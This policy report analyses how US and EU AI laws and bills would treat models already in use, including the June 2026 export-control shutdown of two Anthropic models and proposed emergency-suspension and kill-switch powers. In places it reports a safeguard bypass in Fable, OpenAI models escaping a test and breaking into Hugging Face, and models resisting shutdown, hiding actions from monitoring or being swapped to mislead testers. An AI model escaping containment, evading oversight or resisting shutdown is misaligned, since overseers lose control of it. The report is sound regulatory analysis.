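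The table compares how the bill's definition and two alternatives would treat five changes to a hypothetical hosted model. A company trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, released it before the law, and made the changes over the following year. The first alternative is a strict rule like the one for cigarettes, under which any change counts. The second counts only further training that uses more than a third of the original computing. The Commission's guidelines use that fraction to decide when another company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider.

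| Change to the model | FRONTIER Act definition | Any change counts | More than a third of original computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training it to refuse more questions about weapons | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Further training with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which makes it much better at finding software flaws | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Letting it browse the web and run code | Yes, if this calls for a risk assessment | Yes | No |
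| Letting customers fine-tune it | Yes, if this calls for a risk assessment | Yes | No |
| Publishing its weights | Yes, if this calls for a risk assessment | Yes | No |

The one-third rule covers none of this, including the publication of the weights, which the company can never fully reverse. The further training used less than 7 percent of the original computing, so the company would need six such rounds to exceed a third, and only if the rounds were added together. If each round counted separately, the company could keep changing the model indefinitely without crossing the threshold. Medical devices drifted in the same way through chains of predicate devices.

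The strict rule covers the safety fix as well as the dangerous changes. Under the FRONTIER Act, that would be a small burden, because the company could publish the report on the same day as the fix. Government review would be a much larger burden. At 30 to 60 days per review, five changes submitted one after another would take 150 to 300 days, and customers would keep using the less safe version until the review of the safety fix was finished.

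A good definition would probably depend on how the change affects the model's risks, with an exception for changes that only reduce them. Applying it would require testing, and developers and regulators may disagree about the results. Training a model to refuse more questions can also affect its other behaviour.

Later training counts towards the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations before the law would become a frontier model if its developer added 2 × 10²⁵ afterwards. The developer would then owe the duties that apply to frontier models, even if the product were already two years old.

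The law is less clear when an outsider modifies an open-weight model. A university that lightly fine-tuned a model already above the threshold probably would not count as having trained a frontier model or owe a release report, because a frontier developer must have trained the model using that much computing, and the university used only a tiny fraction of it. There is some doubt because the count of operations includes the original training run. Congress could easily make explicit that the university is not covered.

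### Bills that would require a review before release

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before first releasing it or deploying it after substantial modifications. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, and the developer would generally have to implement its recommendations before releasing or deploying the model.

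On this wording, a model released before the law would be exempt until its developer substantially modified it, because its initial release has already happened. The review requirement would not help if the NSA became worried about an old model that nobody was changing. The definition of a substantial modification would also matter much more here than it does for the FRONTIER Act's report, because a company covered by the requirement would have to wait for a review. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* said the reviews would come before "new versions" are released. If the agency applied that phrase literally, it would cover many more updates than "substantial modifications" would.

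If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway, much as new drugs could go on sale by default before 1962. This rule would prevent a backlog from blocking updates to a model, but an understaffed agency could let most of them through without proper review.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over information, which could include a model's weights. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

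That condition applies to the developer's participation, not to a decision on each new model. It could cover existing models fairly well if "deploy" includes continuing to provide access. The bill defines deploying as an action to release, sell or "otherwise provide access to" a system outside the developer's custody. A company that signs up new customers for an old model is providing access to it. But a developer could argue that it took that action when it first released the model, before the law existed.

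The same wording appears in an older US Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). Anyone "seeking to deploy" a covered frontier model would have had to evaluate it and notify a new office in the Commerce Department. The office could have spent up to 90 days reviewing the model and prohibited its deployment if the developer had not sufficiently reduced chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model would have carried up to ten years in prison.

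The phrase "seeking to deploy" suggests that the company has not yet deployed the model, and the bill called the process a "pre-deployment review". Those words make it hard to apply the review to a model that customers are already using. One could argue that a company provides access again whenever it opens a new account, so it is always seeking to deploy. A court would have reason to be cautious about that argument because the penalty could include prison.

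S. 5616 also did not make modifying a model a trigger for review. If an old model was exempt, its developer could have updated it without a review, unless the office treated the updated version as a different model. The Secretary of Commerce could have issued regulations on when each requirement applied, but the bill gave no instructions about existing models. The bill's cybersecurity standards would have covered existing models better, because the standards protected model weights, and old weights need protection as much as new ones.

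The American AI Security Act clearly covers modified versions of old models but not unchanged ones. Whether the two Senate bills cover unchanged models depends on how a court reads "deploy". Drafters could settle this by adding "or continue to provide access to" after "deploy" and setting a date from which the new wording applies.

### What happens to the bills in January 2027

S. 5616 lapsed about two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended in January 2025. The other three federal bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

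The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. The clauses on existing models could also change, so the July wording indicates the sponsors' approach but may not match a new bill.

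The main announced change is that state laws would survive if they protect the public more than the federal one. In the July version, section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Trahan's July summary, the clause was aimed at statutes such as those in California, New York and Illinois, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws already on the books.

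The July text's starting dates could have left existing models with less oversight than they have now. Section 9 has no delayed start, but the federal framework would not be due for a year. In the meantime, California could have lost the power to enforce its own framework requirement. The revised approach would probably avoid that gap, because a state duty protects the public more than a federal duty that has not started.

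Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the new Congress, according to Lau and colleagues. They could advance a bill through committee without Republican support. But they would be short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. A bill would therefore need some Republican support, and the parties might negotiate over any transition rule for existing models.

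| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Existing model left unchanged | Existing model after a substantial modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Must comply by 2 August 2027 | Same deadline if the original provider updates it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force; main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Exempt, except that systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 | Covered after a significant change in design |
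| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Covered by a large developer's framework and by incident reporting; no release report | Release report also required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Probably covered by audits of the developer | Probably covered by audits of the developer |
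| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Pending in the House; under revision | Covered by incident reporting and, for large developers, by the framework and registration; no release report | Release report also required |
| American AI Security Act | Pending in the House | Exempt from review | NSA review before deployment |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Pending in the Senate | Covered if "deploy" includes continuing access | Same, as the bill does not turn on modification |
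| S. 5616 | Lapsed in January 2025 | Probably exempt from review; cybersecurity standards would have applied | Unclear, as the bill had no modification trigger |

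## Could a government suspend an AI model that was never licensed?

A government can suspend an unlicensed model if another law gives it the power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models that had never needed a licence, and within hours the company switched both off for every customer. Commerce's authority was doubtful. Two bills in Congress would create a clearer emergency power, but neither would cover every model already in use.

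### Powers over licences, products and companies

Phenformin, a diabetes pill on the US market since the late 1950s, could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that was often fatal. The FDA had begun the usual process for withdrawing approval, but that could have taken more than a year. In July 1977 Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, suspended the approval under the 1962 drug law's "imminent hazard" clause, which no Secretary had used before.

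Califano gave doctors about 90 days to move patients to other treatments, so the emergency order did not take effect immediately. Some doctors sued to keep the drug, but a federal judge refused to block the suspension. The FDA withdrew the approval permanently in November 1978.

Califano used his power to suspend phenformin's approval, which made the drug illegal to sell under the general ban on unapproved new drugs. If the law had never required an approval, he would have had nothing to suspend.

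The FDA can also act against a product or its seller. It can ask a court to seize goods that break the law, or to order a company to stop selling them. It can ban a medical device that poses an unreasonable and substantial risk. In 2017 it banned powdered surgical gloves, including those already in hospital stockrooms. If a device will probably cause serious injury or death, the agency can order the maker to stop distributing it immediately. It can then hold a hearing and, after that, require a recall.

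The government can use these powers whether or not it has approved the product, but it has to show that the product is dangerous or breaks some law. Congress has passed nothing comparable to the device law to cover AI models, so officials who wanted to stop a model in June 2026 had to find a power that Congress had written for something else.

### The June 2026 export controls

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. In the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the disclaimer of mandatory licensing covers only "this section", which sets up voluntary reviews of new models. Another clause preserves the authority that agencies have under other laws. The order therefore created no licensing system, but it did not stop an agency from using an older statute to require a licence.

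Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most capable models, without a licence from his department. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

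The restriction applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the order as a recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

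Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5. In its letter, Commerce noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases for both models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that neither model needed a licence any longer, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

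Commerce had no licence to suspend, so it created a licence requirement for two models already on sale and made it effective before Anthropic could apply. This amounted to an immediate ban, the harshest of the transition rules, and Commerce imposed it on one company by private letter.

### What export law could reach

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce uses to tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting semiconductors to China, but had never sent one this broad.

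Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on items that foreign military-intelligence agencies might obtain. The regulation covers particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country.

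*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes control over a model's weights, its outputs and access to it. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the provider's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees but hardly any customers. Some of those employees might be needed to fix the problem. Outputs could count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack, but the letter named whole models rather than particular outputs.

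Commerce therefore needed to show that using a model remotely is an export, which was the weakest part of its case. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

The regulations treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends a prompt sees only the answer, not the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that rivals can train a copy of a model on its answers, a technique called distillation. This reply has some force, since Anthropic has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. However, the same rule excludes compiled software,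 even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

Even if Commerce was right about access, the letter did not restrict Americans. A provider that had already verified its customers' nationality could have kept both models running for US citizens and permanent residents. The regulations also exempt widely disseminated software. This exemption is a plausible defence for Anthropic, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. It would be a much stronger defence for the publisher of an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded.

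Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a court little reason to rule on the claim.

### How officials, Anthropic and critics judged the order

David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, gave the administration's account. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards that would make a cyber weapon operable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he said, and turned to export controls when it refused.

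Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

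Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which mainly involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration and found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. But it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a clear and fair process set out in statute.

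Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, and Kessler's testimony, as reported, added no technical detail. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models, so if those models could do the same things, removing two achieved little. If Fable could do much more than its rivals, officials had a good reason to treat it differently, and they could have strengthened their case by explaining the difference to Anthropic.

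Critics on the left and the right objected to the process. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress accepts that the government may have had a legitimate reason to act, but warns that an administration could use such a power to punish opponents. Some observers suspected that the order was such a punishment, because the Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the free-market R Street Institute asks whether the government can now shut down an American laboratory whenever somebody reports a vulnerability. CEPA, a foreign policy institute, objected that the order had hurt people using the models to defend computer systems.

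At the government's request, and without waiting for a letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the general public. The administration cleared a broad launch in July, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites. The centre considers this licensing in all but name, and that description seems fair for new models.

Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence Commerce had, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first and who would decide when to lift the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced emergency-power bills five weeks later.

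### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of Obernolte's bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, July text). This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping with certain weapons, acting without meaningful human oversight or evading control.

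The power to suspend a model does not depend on a licence or a release date, so it would almost certainly cover an old hosted model with paying customers.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination of the risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger were too close. Suppose that Commerce served an order on 1 March:

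- **By 11 March:** the developer may ask for an expedited hearing.
- **By 10 April:** if it asked on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide.
- **15 April:** the provisional order lapses after 45 days, unless a final order has replaced it.
- **Mid-July:** a final order issued in mid-April lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. That puts the burden of proof on the government, but "adequate" is probably a fairly low standard. The Secretary could also choose the hearing officer.

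A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. If Commerce let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer might never get a ruling on whether the order had been lawful.

The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but only with a new written finding based on current facts. Keeping an old model off the market for two years would take about eight findings. The Secretary would have to lift an order once its stated conditions had been met, and answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

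Section 8 addresses several questions from the June letter to Lutnick. An order under Section 8 would have to describe the risk and anything the developer could do to remove it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. Commerce gave Anthropic no such explanation in June.

The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any action outside Section 8 that was taken substantially on that ground.

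The clause might not have stopped the June letter, because Commerce cited the danger that foreign military-intelligence agencies would obtain the technology. A future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the clause did not apply. A court would then have to decide what had really motivated the order. The clause also covers only frontier models, so the developer of a smaller model would have less protection from export controls than a larger competitor.

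It is also unclear whether Commerce could have met section 8's standard in June. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". Anthropic could have argued that such help was already available from GPT-5.5, which anyone could use. But another part of the definition excludes public information only if a source other than an AI model provides it, so Commerce could have replied that GPT-5.5 did not count.

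### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a shutdown after a "covered incident". Lieu introduced the bill with Representative Nathaniel Moran on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

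Such an incident must already have happened. It could involve a system resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, pursuing a goal its developer never intended, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Some of these triggers require very little harm, so a model that concealed one trivial action would qualify, even though one that was about to help someone attack a power grid might not.

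DHS could not have used the bill against Fable in June, because the reported problem was that people could misuse the model, not that the model had misbehaved. The bill might not even have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a structured test, which the bill excludes, and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so DHS might restrict one feature or a group of accounts and leave the rest of the service running. The bill also suggests that DHS consider requiring companies to be able to move essential services to an earlier version of the same system. An older model could then serve as a safe fallback for a newer one, which is a practical reason to keep some older models in service.

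The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider. DHS would then have five days to answer, and the request would count as refused if it didn't. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill does not require DHS to prove its case at a hearing before the order takes effect, and it sets no expiration date for orders. A developer would therefore get into court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but a suspension could last indefinitely without any new finding.

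Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argue that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might do only what the official standard requires. The shutdown requirement seems easier to defend than the power to give orders, because a company with a tested off switch could use it before DHS heard of the problem.

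### Three existing models

Whether these powers would work depends on the model. Suppose a company trained a hosted model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations before either bill became law and earns more than $500 million a year from it. A second hosted model was trained with only 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A third model is as large as the first, but its developer published the weights for free and thousands of people have copies.

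The FRONTIER Act's threshold is based on the number of computing operations, while the AI Kill Switch Act's is based on the cost of computing. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, so the two thresholds are fairly close. But the cost test uses the "prevailing" price of cloud computing. If DHS applied current prices to old models and the rental price halved, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million and fall below the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold, even though its abilities had not changed.

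Anthropic's draft bill would instead require a court order to suspend a model. That would protect developers better against political misuse, because an official would have to persuade a judge first. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but they would need evidence they could understand.

| Power | Large hosted model | Smaller hosted model | Open-weight model already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
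| Export control letter | Foreign users only, if remote access counts as an export | Same, as there is no size threshold | Probably very little, because of the exception for published software |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Yes | No | The developer would have to stop offering it; most copies would keep running |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, after a covered incident | No, unless DHS widened the definitions | Only a company that hosts it and earns at least $500 million from it |
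| Court order, as in Anthropic's draft | Yes, if a judge agrees | Only if the law's definitions include it | Only people the court can identify and reach |

Neither House bill covers the smaller hosted model. If its developer found a way to make it much more dangerous with little extra computing, the Commerce Secretary could not use section 8, because the model would still be below the threshold. DHS would have more flexibility, since the AI Kill Switch Act requires it to update its definitions every year and to consider what systems can do. But updating them takes a new rule, which is too slow for an emergency.

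A section 8 order against the open-weight model would automatically apply to versions that other people had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. But a stranger who had downloaded the weights a year earlier and was running them alone would probably not be bound, even though the order named the model.

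The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue test could exclude the publisher of a free model. The act could still cover a large cloud company that hosts someone else's open-weight model, while section 8 would generally cover that company only if it was working with the developer. Each bill would therefore cover some parties the other would miss, but neither would cover a copy on a private server.

### What a licence would add

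A licence would not have made the June shutdown faster, since Anthropic complied within hours. But that speed depended on Anthropic obeying an order with a doubtful legal basis. Another company might have kept its model running and challenged the order in court. A clear suspension power would make that less likely, whether or not the law also required a licence.

The burden of proof makes a bigger difference. Suppose a developer released a large model in 2025 and never tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Under a licensing law, the regulator could refuse a licence until the developer ran the tests. Under section 8, the Secretary would need evidence of an imminent risk, and the lack of tests would not be enough, so DHS would have to wait for an incident. Emergency powers suit known dangers, but the dangers of many existing products are unknown because nobody has looked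 for them.

A licence applicant also has to supply information. Section 8 does not let the Secretary demand access to a model, so the Secretary would depend on outside research and the reports required elsewhere in the act. A smaller developer's incident reports might contain nothing about a model that had not yet caused harm. The AI Kill Switch Act would let DHS issue subpoenas and conduct investigations, an advantage over a regulator that can only read what companies send. In June, officials knew something about Fable's safeguards partly because Anthropic had let them test the model before its launch. The Congressional Research Service notes that the voluntary system would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

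A licensing requirement adds much less control over weights that people have already downloaded. The regulator could refuse a licence to the publisher and to large hosting companies, which would make the model harder to find and more expensive to run at scale. But a user who ignored an emergency order would probably ignore a licensing law too.

The government would then have to limit the harm in other ways. Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities and directed prosecutors to prioritise crimes committed with AI. If a downloaded model is good at finding flaws in software, repairing those flaws protects people even while the copies keep running. Nobody can patch the human body this way, so a model that helps people make biological weapons would be much harder to deal with after release.

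## How could an AI licensing law cover models already in use?

A licensing law must cover the models already in use to make developers test them. How it should cover them depends partly on how long they would stay in use anyway. Developers often retire a hosted model little more than a year after releasing it, but nobody can retire an open-weight model in the same way.

### How long hosted models last

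In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 18 Claude models that customers could still use. Anthropic planned to retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027 and Mythos Preview on a date not yet set. For the other 16, it promised only a minimum period of availability, apparently one year from release. The last of these periods ends on 9 November 2027.

Most models slightly outlast the minimum. The eleven retired Claude models with a date in their names lasted between 12 and 25 months from that date, with a median of 14. This roughly fits what Anthropic tells users, which is that it has announced the retirement of most models around a year after release.

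The table applies those lifetimes to the 18 models, starting from 3 December 2026. It assumes that Mythos Preview will go within a year.

| If each model lasts | Gone after one year | Gone after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, the minimum | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| 14 months, the median | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| 25 months, the longest so far | 3 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

OpenAI has kept some models longer. Judging by the dated names in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 lasted 40 months and the first version of GPT-4o lasted 29. GPT-5 was due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. Lifetimes may have fallen less than these figures suggest, because a 2025 model that lasts 40 months cannot be on a list of retired models yet. This problem mostly doesn't affect the Claude figures, because Anthropic has retired every dated model from before October 2025.

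OpenAI's list covers only models it has decided to shut down, so it can't be used to work out what share of all its models they make up. But a model released in December 2026 would be shut down by April 2028 if it lasted as long as GPT-5, and would outlast a three-year transition by a few months if it lasted as long as GPT-4.

A three-year transition would be close to a permanent exemption for most hosted models, because developers would retire them before the licence requirement applied.

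Developers choose these retirement dates, though, and can change them. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones. If a law exempted old models and made new ones wait for a licence, developers would have more reason to keep old models in service, as happened with coal boilers. Retirement can also be reversed. Anthropic had already committed to preserving its models' weights when it retired Opus 3 in January 2026, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models it hosts. A law that relied on retirement would have to treat a returning model as new.

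Legislators could also use the notice periods in the schedules as a starting point when setting a deadline, since businesses already cope with them. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI gives at least six months for its main models but as little as two weeks for some previews, and it may move faster if a model raises safety concerns.

### Open-weight models and a worked example

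When OpenAI retires a hosted model, customers also lose access to the versions they have fine-tuned. Fine-tuned versions of an open-weight model remain usable even if its publisher withdraws the original, and nobody has to register them. The longer a transition period lasts, the larger the share of existing models that will be open-weight.

Suppose a licensing law takes effect on 1 January 2028 and applies to three products:

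- **Harbor** is a hosted model that its developer released on 1 March 2027.
- **Juniper** is an open-weight model that another developer published on the same day.
- **CodeJuniper** is a copy of Juniper that a cloud company fine-tuned for programming that summer. Customers pay the cloud company for access.

If Harbor lasts 14 months, its developer will retire it around 1 May 2028, four months after the law takes effect. Juniper has no retirement date.

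### Exemption until modification

Under this rule, the developer has no duty until it substantially changes the model. The new version then needs approval, and if the regulator is late in deciding, customers keep using the old version.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing frontier AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, and includes a way to avoid delaying safety fixes. A developer that wanted to fix a safety flaw in an approved model would notify the regulator. The model would normally stay in use while the developer reran a sample of its safety tests, whose size would depend on the change. An existing model may have no earlier results to compare with, so its developer would first have to run the same tests on the old version.

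A developer could keep the exemption by leaving the model alone and improving the software around it. *Certified Safe* explains that a program that prompts a model many times and submits only the best answer can improve performance without changing the model. The exemption would therefore need to end after a significant change to the product as a whole. The developer could also secretly replace the model. To make that harder, the law could require the developer to submit a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights do. Comparing fingerprints would reveal that the weights had changed, but not whether the change mattered.

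Juniper's published file never changes, so it would stay exempt indefinitely. The cloud company would need approval the next time it substantially modified CodeJuniper, even though it might know little about how Juniper's developer had trained the original.

### A deemed licence with conditions

Congress could instead treat every existing model as licensed from the first day and attach conditions to the licence. Smith suggests that licences could require companies to keep testing a deployed model and to monitor its inputs and outputs for dangerous behaviour. Harbor's developer could do both. Juniper's publisher could test its model but could not see how people used their own copies. The cloud company could monitor CodeJuniper, so the law should probably require whoever runs a model for others to monitor it.

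The licences that Congress gave to old drugs in 1962 lasted until the FDA withdrew them. Giving AI licences a fixed expiry date would put more pressure on developers. But under the Administrative Procedure Act, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while an agency is considering a renewal application that the holder filed on time. Unless Congress overrode that rule, the model would stay in use while the regulator delayed its decision.

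A developer could exploit this by applying for renewal just before the deadline and keeping the model in use until its retirement while the application waits in the regulator's queue. Many hosted models last only 14 months, so a delay of a few months might be enough.

### An application deadline

Suppose a law requires developers of existing models to apply for a licence by 1 January 2029 and lets the models stay on sale during the regulator's review. The e-cigarette deadline showed that such a date makes companies act, but that many will send incomplete applications. Requiring a minimum set of test results before an application counts would help, because otherwise even a hopeless application would keep a model on sale until the review ended.

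Harbor's developer would probably never apply, because it would have retired the model eight months before the deadline. Congress could formally let developers skip the application if they committed to a retirement date. The regulator would then not have to review a model that was about to be retired, as long as the developer could not bring it back without approval.

If the regulator is late, Harbor's successors and other pending models stay on sale. Congress could limit this to six months, say, but after that the regulator would have to either remove a model that many people used or decline to enforce the law, as the FDA did with the biggest e-cigarette brands.

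The deadline could also make Juniper unavailable, because a publisher that earns nothing from downloads may take the file down rather than pay for an application. The cloud company would then have to apply for CodeJuniper without the original training records, relying on tests of the finished model.

In the drug review, the FDA's finding about one product also applied to its copies. For AI models, probably only a rejection should carry over to fine-tuned versions. *Certified Safe* cites research in which fine-tuning undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2, so an approval of Juniper would not show that CodeJuniper was safe. But if the regulator rejected Juniper because it could help someone build a weapon, the regulator could reasonably assume that CodeJuniper could too, unless the cloud company proved otherwise.

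### Calling in selected models

A regulator could also leave most existing models alone and select only the most capable ones for review. The developer of a selected model would have to provide access and test results within a set period, perhaps 90 days, or stop offering the model. The FDA used a similar method for old high-risk medical devices.

If the regulator never calls a model in for review, the model stays on sale, which is why the device review took 43 years. Congress could reduce that risk by choosing the first group itself, for instance by requiring developers to submit every model that scored above a set level on a test of cyber capabilities by a fixed date. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to start its testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier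 AI*.

A regulator knows more about an existing model than about one still in training, because the existing model has real users and perhaps a record of incidents. The regulator could also download Juniper and test it without asking permission. CodeJuniper would need its own test, because training it for programming might have made it better at finding software flaws.

A developer might try to make its model look weaker in tests than in use. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not in normal driving. An AI developer could give testers a different version of its model from the one it sold. The regulator could catch a crude substitution by opening ordinary customer accounts and comparing the answers, but a model's answers are partly random, so small differences would be hard to spot. Even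 if the developer is honest, testers may miss abilities that users find later, so the regulator would have to screen old models again from time to time.

### A licence held by the developer

A company-wide licence would cover every model a developer offers, old or new. To get one, the company would need to have an acceptable safety plan and test all its models. The regulator might then rule on a dozen companies' applications instead of on each model separately, although someone would still have to examine the models.

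If the regulator refused the licence or let it lapse, the company would have to take all its models offline at once. A regulator would rarely do that to a company with millions of customers, so it would probably issue a provisional licence if its decision was late. The regulator would also need the power to withdraw a single model, because otherwise it would have no penalty mild enough to use.

Anthropic's draft bill also organises oversight by company, but without a licence. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and its models. In the framework behind the draft, a company that trains very large models is covered if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These reviews could cover the largest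 developers' existing models.

A developer could avoid the licensing requirement by transferring an old model to an exempt company. Harbor's owner might sell the model to a small firm or publish its weights. To cover CodeJuniper, the law would have to require large hosting companies, as well as developers, to hold licences.

Company licences do have one advantage, because a developer wants the regulator's goodwill for its next model. *An FDA for AI?*, a 2024 paper by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell quoted in *Certified Safe*, makes this point about drug companies, which behave well because their profits depend on future approvals. AI developers replace their models even faster, so the incentive may be stronger for them. It would have little effect on a publisher with no plans for another model.

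| Design | Harbor (hosted) | Juniper (open-weight) | CodeJuniper (hosted copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
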